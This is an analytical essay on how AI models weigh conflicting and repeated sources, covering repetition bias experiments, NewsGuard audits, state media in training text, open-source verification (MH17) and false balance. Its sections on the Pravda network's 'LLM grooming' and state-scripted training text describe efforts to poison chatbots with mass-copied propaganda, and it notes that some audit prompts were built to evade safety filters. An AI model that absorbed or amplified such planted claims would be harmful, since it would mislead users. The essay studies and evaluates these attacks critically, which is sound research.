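In some threads, Pradhan and Goley added a hint that the analyst, the institution or the third party had a conflict of interest. These disclosures moved the index toward the analyst by an average of only 0.018. Describing a suitable method with valid statistics had about 25 times that effect. Even when all the others disagreed with the analyst, disclosures moved the index by 0.056.

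This is weak evidence that models ignore interests, because the hints were mild and some didn't reveal a conflict of interest. In the customer scenario, the analyst mentioned having built the model "when I sourced them", which a reader has to recognise as a stake in the deal. In one version of the disease scenario, the supposed disclosure was that the analyst's model had predicted the spring surge two weeks before the state did, which is a good reason to trust the analyst. The large models that Wu and colleagues tested adjusted much more when a scenario stated what the speaker would earn.

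### What independence means

A claim that passes every internal check may still be false, so a reader also needs outside evidence. Two reports are independent if neither derives from the other and they do not derive from the same original observation. Their likelihood ratios then multiply:

new odds = old odds × ratio of the first report × ratio of the second report

Strictly, the multiplication also requires that the two sources share no cause of error. Two witnesses who watched the depot fire through the same smoke could make the same mistake without speaking to each other.

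The government's announcement of a drone strike has a likelihood ratio of only 1.36, because the government would often blame a drone even if there had been none. Forty websites copy the announcement. A reader who treated the copies as forty independent reports would raise 1.36 to the fortieth power and get odds of about 200,000 to 1.

| Copies counted as independent reports | Combined ratio | Probability of a drone, starting from 0.5 |
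|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 450 | 0.998 |
| 40 | 200,000 | 0.999995 |

The forty pages all trace back to one announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, so the probability stays at 0.58. If the copies were counted as independent reports, ten of them would outweigh the report of a neutral observer with equally good access, which had a likelihood ratio of 19.

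If a site would repeat the announcement whether or not it was true, its copy has a ratio of 1. A copy can add evidence if the copier checks first. Suppose a newspaper has a correspondent in the town and would print the announcement 90% of the time if it was true, but only 45% of the time if it was false, because the correspondent would often discover that it was false. The newspaper's decision to print then has a ratio of 2, even if it reproduces the announcement word for word.

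Often a reader can't tell whether one source copied another, and even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of the benefit of a second report. Suppose a second hospital clerk also reports 31 deaths, and each clerk would give that figure with a probability of 0.8 if it was right and 0.2 if it was wrong. If the clerks used separate lists, their agreement on 31 is 16 times as likely when the figure is right as when it is wrong. If the second clerk copied the first, that ratio is 4. For a reader who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, the ratio is 6 rather than the average of 10, because two clerks are much more likely to agree on a wrong figure if one copied the other.

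### Tracing reports to their origin

Identical wording suggests copying, and identical mistakes suggest it more strongly. Many reporters could independently write that a depot exploded on Tuesday, but if six sites misspell the depot's street in the same way, they probably share a source. A mostly copied page may still contain something new. If one of forty websites running the same story also sent a photographer who counted 20 coffins, a program that deletes near-duplicates could discard the only new observation.

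Ownership is not a reliable guide to independence in this sense. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* traced quotations as they spread between news outlets and estimated which outlets caused others to use them. It estimated that Russian state media caused 24.7% of the cases in which Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station, used a quotation after another outlet had. An outlet can quote an official to challenge them, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the station's reporting was propaganda. But if a state agency and the station carried the same official's account of an explosion, their reports would count as only one account.

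### How repetition sways a model

Experiments by Schuster and colleagues show how far models are from this kind of accounting. In their set of 7,440 conflicting pairs of tables, a second copy of a social media account's table was enough to overturn the models' usual preference for a government source. The models could also prefer an unattributed table if it appeared twice, though they normally trusted such tables less than any attributed one.

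The researchers measured preference as the change in an answer's probability when the tables named sources. By this measure, the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

The researchers added the option "Can't be answered", a sensible reply to two equally plausible tables, but with sources attached, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%. Asking a model which source is more credible is also an imperfect guide to its behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer was the opposite of the preference it showed when choosing between tables.

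Of the 13 models, only the largest Llama fully returned to its original preferences when told to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition.

### Training a model to disregard repetition

Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task. They kept a frozen copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. The student's training minimised this loss, a number that is lower when the student does better:

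loss = λ × KL(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + (1 − λ) × KL(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. With λ at 0.2, the second term had four times the weight of the first.

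For example, suppose the teacher gives the government's version a probability of 0.7 when each table appears once. The student also gives it 0.7 in that case, but only 0.4 when the rival table appears twice. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15. Training reduces the loss by bringing the 0.4 back toward 0.7. A final 200 steps used only the first term, to recover more of the original preferences.

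The researchers trained the student model on newspapers and private individuals, added an instruction to assess credibility, and tested it on governments and social media accounts. When the choice was between a government table and an unattributed one, repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 percentage points and the student model's by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government table, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the alternative was a social media account, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

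These are good results for less than an hour of training, but they cover only one small model and exact copies of tables, whereas news sites reword what they copy. The method also preserves the teacher's source preferences, whether or not they are sound. In the depot case, the trained model might stop counting the forty copies as separate evidence but still favor the government's claim because it comes from a government.

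A more basic difficulty is that some agreement deserves extra weight. If two witnesses separately counted 31 bodies, their accounts could look like one table repeated. A model that learned to disregard every repeated figure would discard real confirmation. The experiments don't test for this, because nothing in the tables shows whether two accounts come from separate observations. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which states where each report came from, comes closer to testing the skill a model needs.

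### Networks of copied claims

Some publishers produce copies in bulk, such as the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based, pro-Kremlin sites. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, six of ten chatbots repeated as fact one of the network's fabricated stories about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, concluded in March 2025 that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers. People now call this tactic LLM grooming. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

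*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this interpretation. In April 2025 its researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. The citations came almost entirely from Copilot and from prompts about obscure details, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers blame data voids, topics on which reliable information is so scarce that a search returns whatever exists.

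They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for counting answers as failures even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. If the last criticism is right, the 33% is too high. But the 5% isn't a reliable estimate of how often chatbots fail either, because it comes from 13 prompts on a single day.

The pattern of citations can't settle whether the network is targeting chatbots. Both explanations predict that chatbots will cite Pravda sites on obscure topics, because a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as targeting data voids, and Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Better evidence would come from the operators'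 own plans, or from comparing chatbots' answers on a topic before and after the network started writing about it. The operators' boasts wouldn't help much, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

The distinction matters less for a chatbot deciding how much weight to give a page. Whatever the network intended, its 150 sites do not provide 150 independent confirmations of a claim. Blocking the sites by name only partly solves the problem. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. A system that traced the claim to its origin would have identified the posts as another copy.

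False claims can also reach an answer through reputable pages. *Stochastic lies*, an audit of three chatbots in October 2023, found that Kremlin-affiliated sources accounted for less than 1% of Perplexity's references, but 36% of its answers about the war in Ukraine didn't fully match the baseline set by three experts. The researchers suggest that a model may pick up a false claim from an article that mentions it only to debunk it. The baseline also has a weakness, because its range for Russian deaths relies partly on Ukrainian authorities, who have a stake in the number.

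### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard regularly audits how often leading chatbots repeat false claims from the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Much of the increase may be because chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in 2024 but answered all of them a year later. Counting refusals, the share of responses that failed to debunk the claim fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate above 28% for January. The claims change from one audit to the next, so differences of a few percentage points may mean little.

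NewsGuard (2025) gives an explanation close to the data-void account for the 40% failure rate it reported for June 2025. It found that during fast-moving events, reliable reports were often scarce or late, and repetition drowned them out. The first morning after the depot explosion would be such a moment.

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, a NewsGuard audit from July, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims in English and Mandarin, two languages with very different supplies of news. Some prompts asked about the claim neutrally, and others assumed it was true. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 24% of the English answers and 33% of the Mandarin ones.

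One claim was that eight million people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of the petition when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin it confirmed the petition "according to multiple media reports" and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. DeepSeek's chatbot cited the Chinese-language site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Microsoft's Copilot cited an English-language site in a network of 13 fake news sites. Viginum, the French government's watchdog for foreign interference, says Chinese state media employees run the network.

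A model could have treated the claim as doubtful without tracing any of these sources. Eight million people is more than a third of Taiwan's population, counting children. A petition of that size would be among the largest events in the island's politics, and it would be strange if only state media and their imitators had reported it.

Lin and Blachez attribute the language gap to the supply of sources, and suggest that few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news. Chatbots repeated the claims about Taiwan 35% of the time, compared with 20% for claims about the West, which offers some support for this explanation. But Taiwan has a large free press that publishes in Mandarin, so a shortage of reporting can't be the whole explanation. Search tools may rank those outlets poorly or fail to retrieve them.

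The overall gap is plausible but imprecise, because it depends on ten claims. The results for individual chatbots are much less reliable. Meta's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, which is a change from two answers out of 20 to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Some of the tested systems are also old, such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0.

### Copies in the training text

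A system can try to trace the pages it retrieves, but claims that a model learned in training are much harder to trace. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that also appear in articles the Chinese state scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

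To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model, extra training on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text also shifted the answers in this direction, but less.

Developers don't publish the training text of commercial models, so the evidence about them is indirect. Several commercial models completed a distinctive state-media phrase 3% to 10% of the time when given its first half. Waight and colleagues report that nine human judges, who didn't know which language an answer came from, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. A favourable answer may contain no false statements, and people who write in Chinese may be more positive about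 China for reasons unrelated to the state. The researchers acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were elsewhere on the web, where a reader would have had little reason to suspect that a government had scripted the text. Removing state media sites from the training text would therefore leave most of the copies in place. Once a model has learned a claim from these copies, it can repeat the claim without citing a source, so the user can't trace where it came from.

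## Open-source verification and how far models can do it

Some claims can be checked against publicly available evidence other than the texts that repeat them, such as a bystander's video, a burn mark on a satellite image or a row of new graves. This is called open-source verification. It is useful in a partisan dispute because other people can repeat the check instead of taking the investigator's word for the result.

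### From a video to a place and a time

The phone video of the depot explosion got the grade F6 because nobody had tied it to this place and night. Investigators would usually start by looking for the first upload. They run still frames from the video through a reverse image search, which finds similar pictures online, and look for the oldest match. A copy from two years before the explosion would show that the video is of something else. Finding no older copy is weaker evidence that the video is new, since people may have deleted older copies or shared them only in private messages. The earliest uploader may also have the original file, whose metadata (data the camera stores with the recording) can include a time and coordinates. Platforms often strip metadata, though, and anyone can edit it.

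The next step is geolocation, which means matching what the camera recorded to a map or satellite image. Investigators look for features that rarely occur together, such as a water tower, two chimneys and a sharp bend in the road. They then use alignments between features to work out where the camera was. If the tower exactly hides one chimney, the camera was somewhere on the line through both. A second alignment gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

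In daylight, shadows help to date a picture:

tan(angle of the sun above the horizon) = height of object / length of its shadow

If a 3-metre post casts a 4-metre shadow, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. At a known place on a known date, the sun reaches that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which it was. The depot exploded at night, so investigators would need other clues. A wet road in the video would rule out a night when the local weather station recorded no rain. Satellite images can also narrow down the date. If the depot is intact in Monday's image and gone in Thursday's, it was destroyed between the two.

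Investigators can check videos of an explosion against each other if they were filmed from different positions. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if the bang comes three seconds after the flash, the camera was about a kilometre from the explosion. The explosion was therefore somewhere on a circle of that radius around the camera. Circles from two cameras usually cross at two points, and a third camera shows which is right. A video from another night would probably give a circle that doesn't pass through that point.

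Investigators save everything early, because uploaders delete posts and platforms remove graphic ones. They also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file at all. A matching hash years later shows that the file hasn't changed since they collected it, but not that it was genuine to begin with. The chain of custody is a log of who has held the file, when, and what they did with it.

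### The Berkeley Protocol and lateral reading

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is an international standard for this work. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses.

Under the Protocol, investigators consider several hypotheses at once and write down what they know, what they assume and what they don't know. They use more than one search engine, because the same query can give very different results, and they record the searches that led to relevant material. To meet the minimum standard for court evidence, they save a page's address, its source code and a dated capture of the full page. Ideally they also save the embedded media, the metadata, relevant comments, the collector's name and a hash. They leave one copy untouched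 and analyse another. They describe the oldest version they can find as the first copy *found* online, since an older one may have existed.

Investigators verify the source, the file and the content, and check whether the three are consistent. This resembles the separate grades of the Admiralty code, but the vocabulary differs. Judges in international trials assess the "credibility" of a witness and the "reliability" of the testimony, while intelligence officers use the two words almost the other way round.

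To assess a source, investigators look at its other posts, its affiliations and its income. If an account posts a video from a war zone, they check whether its surrounding posts suggest that the owner is there. These checks resemble lateral reading, in which a reader leaves a page to see what others say about its author. Suppose that a website called the Border Casualty Monitor reports 60 deaths at the depot. It has a sober design and a long page about its methods, but a search for its director's name turns up an old press release that lists the same person as a ministry spokesman. Reading the site alone would not have revealed this. The connection doesn't refute the figure, but it means that the site's agreement with the ministry adds little support for it.

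Lateral reading is less reliable in a partisan dispute because each side's outlets will describe the other side's as propaganda. The reader therefore has to check whether those outside opinions are independent, just as with reports of the explosion.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 came down over eastern Ukraine, where the army was fighting separatists, and all 298 people on board died. Ukraine blamed the separatists and Russia. Russia denied any involvement and presented material meant to show that Ukraine was responsible. In November 2022, Dutch judges ruled in the trial of four men accused of involvement. They found that a Buk anti-aircraft missile had hit the plane, and that it had been fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist-held territory (District Court of The Hague, *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022).

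Photographs of a smoke trail were important in locating the launch site. A witness took one set from a balcony in the town of Torez. Forensic experts examined the camera and memory card and found no tampering, and the Dutch weather service verified the time. Investigators found a second set on the internet. Nobody identified the photographer, but landmarks showed that the pictures were taken from a block of flats in Snizhne. Each set gave only a direction, and the two directions crossed slightly west of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images from 20 and 21 July showed a dark patch and wide vehicle tracks in a field there that were absent on 16 July.

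Other pictures showed how the launcher got there. On the day of the crash, people in Donetsk, Makiivka, Zuhres and Torez photographed or filmed a Buk launcher heading east on the same white-cabbed lorry. Further footage showed it driving south from Snizhne under its own power. The launcher carried four missiles in Makiivka, but a video from Luhansk early the next morning showed one missing. In intercepted phone calls, separatists described the same journey, and phone mast data showed their phones moving along the route.

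Much of the decisive evidence was not open source. Public footage could show a launcher on a road, but identifying what had hit the plane required fragments from the wreckage and from a crew member's body. The court also heard from M58, a witness who had served with the separatists near the field and described the launch. The judges gave little weight to M58's times and distances, which had changed between interviews, but accepted the account of the launch and of the joy that turned to horror when people realised it was a passenger plane. Testimony against one's own side usually deserves extra weight, though a protected witness may have other motives.

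The judges also considered several rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The missile came from near Zaroshchenske | The smoke trail, satellite images, witness and calls all pointed to Pervomaiskyi, and other experts could not reproduce the calculation behind this claim |
| Ukraine fired at an Air India plane and hit MH17 by mistake | The Air India plane was out of range, and the launcher's radar would have been pointing away from MH17 |
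| The separatists staged their calls to mislead the enemy | Photos and videos showed a real launcher on the route the calls described |
| The fragment in the body was too light to come from a Buk's bow-tie-shaped pieces | In a test explosion, some of these pieces shrank from 8.1 grams to 2.5, and the fragment weighed 5.7 |
| Someone fabricated the evidence | There were many kinds of evidence, much of it appeared within a short time, and experts from uninvolved countries found no tampering |

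The Zaroshchenske claim came from Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that designs and makes the Buk. Few organisations know more about the missile, but the company was under sanctions over the crash and so had an unusually strong interest in the verdict. Russian authorities had also repeatedly presented evidence that was forged or showed signs of tampering. The judges concluded that these links made the company less credible but did not make its findings worthless. They required the company to present its work in a form that others could check, which it failed to do. They gave little weight to an American agency's reports supporting the company, because the agency had simply repeated the company's conclusions. This is a sensible way to treat any interested expert, and a language model could do the same.

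Ukraine was an interested party too, and its security service supplied some of the evidence. The judges noted that prosecutors had labelled this material and checked it separately.

The judges could not establish who gave the order to fire or why, though they thought the crew had mistaken the plane for a military one. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022), the judges sentenced three of the men to life imprisonment and acquitted the fourth, with none of them in court.

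Moscow still denied any involvement after the verdict, Euronews (2022) reported. The council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, later also held Russia responsible, and Russia is contesting that decision at the International Court of Justice, according to RuNews24's *Россия дала бой Совету ИКАО* (2026). Russia intends to use the case to expose bias among the investigators and courts, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

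The complaint of bias has some basis, since the Hague judges criticised the prosecutors for putting evidence online during the trial without the defence's replies, in "blatant disregard of an express decision by the court". But the judges found that the trial was still fair, and the prosecutors' conduct does not affect where the two smoke trail directions cross. To overturn the finding about the launch site, Russia would also need to explain the physical evidence.

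### What would settle the depot dispute

The two sides' accounts of the explosion predict different traces, and much of the evidence could turn up in public.

| Evidence | If a drone hit the depot | If a hidden munitions store blew up |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds before the blast on video | An engine noise or an approaching object | Perhaps a fire already burning |
| Minutes after the blast | One large fuel fire | Repeated bangs, with shells flying out |
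| Photos of debris | Parts of an engine, wing or circuit board | Shell casings and unexploded shells over a wide area |
| Earlier satellite images | Fuel tanks and tanker lorries | Army lorries, new earth banks or guard posts |

Traces from both columns would suggest that a drone had hit a munitions store, which neither side admits. If there were no traces from either, an accidental fuel fire would become more likely. Drone parts alone would not settle who launched the drone, especially if both armies use the same model. Serial numbers or other videos showing the direction it came from might help.

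Even a clear video of the blast wouldn't show how many people were inside, so the death toll needs different checks. Investigators would first ask the clerk where the figure of 31 came from. They would then build a list of names from funeral notices, memorial posts and the depot's staff rota, and compare it with the hospital's list. New graves on satellite images could help to check the total roughly, and military obituaries would help to separate soldiers from civilians. The names would probably settle more of the dispute than the imagery, because opponents could check them, as they can with the Gaza ministry's lists.

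Because the army holds the town, outsiders could do only the parts of this that can be done remotely, while the government could do nearly all of it within days. If weeks passed and the government still hadn't published any names, its figure of 60 would deserve less weight than it did on the first morning.

### What footage leaves out

Someone decides when to start filming, when to stop and what to post. An army that releases drone footage usually picks its hits and leaves out its misses. Some kinds of harm rarely appear online. OHCHR gives the example of an investigator who searches for reports of rape and finds mostly attacks on women of reproductive age, because sexual violence against men, boys and older women is less visible.

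The absence of footage is therefore weak evidence against a strike. Suppose that soldiers in the depot town confiscate phones, so that only one drone strike in ten leaves a public video. The lack of a video then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers the probability of a drone strike only from 0.50 to 0.47. In a city full of security cameras, the lack of a video would be much stronger evidence.

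Fabrication is also getting easier. The cover of the Berkeley Protocol, published in 2020, shows a satellite image that an artist made with AI. The Hague judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much varied evidence so quickly without leaving a trace. That was a strong argument about 2014, but it would be weaker for photos and videos of an explosion today. It still holds for evidence that a forger can't generate on a computer, such as metal fragments in a body. Convincing fakes also help the guilty, who can dismiss real footage as AI-generated.

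Investigators have funders and sympathies too. The Berkeley centre lists the Open Society Foundations, the Oak Foundation and the Sigrid Rausing Trust among its donors, and a government that dislikes those donors may dismiss the centre's work. An investigator's funding and sympathies matter less when readers can repeat each step of the work, but repeating the steps can't reveal a slanted choice of cases. An investigator who verifies only the army's crimes will publish accurate reports that give a misleading picture of the war.

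### Models at geolocation

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 models on 282 tasks built from Google Street View. The models could turn the camera, zoom and move along the road. In one task they had to give the coordinates of their starting point, and the researchers scored them with a formula from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess locations:

score = 5000 × e^(−10d/D)

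Here d is the distance between the guess and the right answer, and D is about 14,917 kilometres. On 42 rounds from the game's world championship, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of about 207 kilometres. The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770 points, or about 70 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. When the researchers stopped the models from moving, which is closer to working from a single video, Opus 4.8 improved to 4,646 points, or about 110 kilometres.

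These results are impressive, but verification needs much more precision. A guess 20 kilometres off scores 4,933 points out of 5,000, but an error that size could easily put a launcher on the wrong side of a front line. When models had to name a place, the five best got the country right 82% to 89% of the time and the street 27% to 45% of the time, though the street figures come from only 11 questions.

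Many of the low scores came from models that ran out of steps or declined to answer. The game penalises "I do not know", but an investigator would often prefer it to a guess. When half of each view was cropped out, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%.

*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in 100 cities and compared the models with six volunteers who had beginner or intermediate experience of the game. The volunteers' median error was 996 kilometres, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's was 5 kilometres. So models now easily beat ordinary people, though not experts. The models did markedly worse in developing countries, and they rarely recovered from a wrong first guess. This failure to recover could be serious in a war, where the first guess may come from a false caption.

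Street View also has little or no coverage of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, so both tests miss many of the places where people dispute atrocities. Neither test lets a model compare the scene with a satellite image, which is how an investigator would confirm a location. On this evidence, a model's answer is a good lead to the location. Neither test includes newer models such as GPT-6 Sol, which may do better.

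### Models at tracing and exposing altered video

In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could expose a manipulated video by finding the original footage. Each model examined frames from the video, searched the web for related clips, compared them and explained what was false. The researchers made the 222 manipulated videos by cutting or reordering real footage, splicing in footage from elsewhere, or adding AI-generated faces, objects and scenes. Three of the nine models also judged all the explanations, including their own, by majority vote.

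The best model, GPT-5.5, identified 61% of the false points and fully explained 43% of the videos. It identified 99% of the false points when editors had spliced in other footage to exaggerate or play down an event, but only 11% to 17% when the material was AI-generated, depending on the type. The best result on any type of AI-generated material was 31%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro on swapped faces.

The researchers kept only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to detect by visual inspection, so these low scores don't show how often models would miss a typical AI-generated video. All 222 videos were manipulated, so the test also can't show how often a model would call a genuine video fake, which in a war could discredit real evidence of a crime.

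The contrast between spliced and generated material still makes sense, because a search can find the original of a recycled clip but not of a scene that never happened. The models also tended to stop searching too early and to fixate on irrelevant details. Yu and colleagues point out that a search based on the video's own story may just return more copies of that story, much as a question with a false premise can mislead a chatbot.

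*MemeTrace* (2026) describes an agent that automates part of this work for memes. It reads the text on the image, looks for a match in a database, and then runs a reverse image search and a web search. If a component called the confidence evaluator finds the evidence insufficient or untrustworthy, the agent searches again. A human investigator might follow the same order. The agent's weak point is probably deciding when to stop, since the models in the video test often stopped too soon.

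### Models as fact-checkers

Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, each model had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the predictions using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight, however common it is.

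From memory alone, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 at best, so some models did no better than chance. But the scoring is harsh because it treats a near miss between neighbouring labels as a complete failure. Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant pages.

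The large gain came when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which raised scores by 233% on average and took the best setup from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack the right information, and that they reason well enough once they have it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because an article that explains why PolitiFact rejected a claim nearly states the label. The models were mostly matching claims to finished checks and reading the result. That skill is useful because politicians repeat claims, but it is different from checking a new one.

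The answer key, PolitiFact's ratings, is also one organisation's judgement. Two careful fact-checkers could agree on every fact and still choose different, adjacent labels. A score of 0.90 therefore measures agreement with PolitiFact, not whether its ratings are fair to both parties. The sources that the models cited when searching leaned left overall, although NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of them as generally credible. The Stanford study doesn't establish whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the supply of articles.

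Newer tests also give mixed results for web search. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that built-in search did not consistently improve three recent models' answers to real users' questions. In the Street View test by Mao and colleagues, search raised the scores of 7 of 13 models on the championship rounds, but only 4 of them on the other locations. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 championship rounds with search on.

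Search works best when someone has already checked a claim and published the result. On the first morning after the depot explosion, a model would find the government's figure on forty websites and no fact-check of it. It could still tell the user what evidence would show which account is right, and that nobody has yet produced that evidence.

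## False balance and false certainty

An answer about a contested claim can show false balance, treating two accounts as equally supported when the evidence favours one, or false certainty, treating a claim as settled when it isn't. People who rated AI answers for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) complained about one-sided answers and about "both sides ism".

False balance and false certainty are both gaps between the probability an answer conveys and the probability the evidence supports, so correcting one can easily cause the other. Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.95 that 31 people died in an old explosion whose victims investigators have named, and 0.50 that a drone hit the depot. A model that can't distinguish the two cases conveys 0.70 for both, which is 0.25 too low for the explosion and 0.20 too high for the depot. A developer who wants more confident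 answers then trains it to convey 0.85. The error for the explosion falls to 0.10, but the error for the depot rises to 0.35. The two errors add up to 0.45 for any single figure between 0.50 and 0.95, so the model can reduce both only if it can distinguish the cases.

Some models change how sure they sound for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of the three models tested retreated into false balance when a user sounded sceptical about science. A Mistral model barely reacted, while a Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly as before. That does little harm when the consensus is real. But the user had expressed only scepticism and given no evidence, and a model that reacts this way might also become surer of a ministry's story because someone doubted it.

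### Balance in climate reporting

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), which sampled 636 news articles on global warming published by four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists had concluded.

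The researchers blamed the professional norm of quoting someone from each side, which a reporter can do without the time or training to check a claim. Interested parties can exploit this norm, because if a newspaper prints every denial at equal length, they benefit from issuing one whether or not it is true.

Boykoff and Boykoff also counted balanced coverage of what to do about warming as biased, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. A blogger at Inkstain accepted in *Boykoff revisited* (2008) that newspapers had misrepresented the science, but objected that the study mixed up scientific findings with judgements about what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, because temperature records can't show how much a country should pay to prevent warming. A newspaper that prints both sides of that argument isn't creating false balance. Someone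 trying to avoid false balance about a fact can end up presenting a value judgement as settled.

The 2004 figures are also out of date, although people still cite them as current. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, about 6% were falsely balanced and 4% denied or played down the human role. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the later one covered different papers and included letters and opinion pieces, but the gap between their results is too large for those differences to explain fully. *Beyond false Balance* (2018), based on 936 articles and a survey of the journalists who wrote them, concludes that the balance norm is no longer the main reason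 climate denial appears in the news.

### What two-sided reports do to readers

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. Despite having the full count, these participants distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split.

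Other experiments found that information about the balance of expert opinion helps. Participants who read a statement emphasising the consensus on climate change gave less weight to people who deny it, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) also reports that describing how expert opinion is divided can reduce the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

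These results are compatible. Koehler compared a count plus two comments with a count alone, while the other researchers found that adding information about the consensus improves a report that already contains conflicting claims. Even with that information, the paired quotations may still leave readers thinking the disagreement is larger than it is. The BBC has adopted this kind of "weight of evidence" reporting, according to *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. A chatbot that quotes one voice per side and adds a sentence about where the evidence points is doing the same, and it should probably also give the weaker side less space.

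### Wikipedia's due-weight rule

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to cover the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. Editors call this due weight. Popularity among the public or among editors doesn't count, so a belief held by millions may get a sentence, or no mention, in the main article on a subject.

One objection is that the rule only moves the dispute to which sources count as reliable. If the government's supporters trust only state newspapers and the rebels' supporters trust only rebel ones, both can follow the rule and still write opposite articles about the depot.

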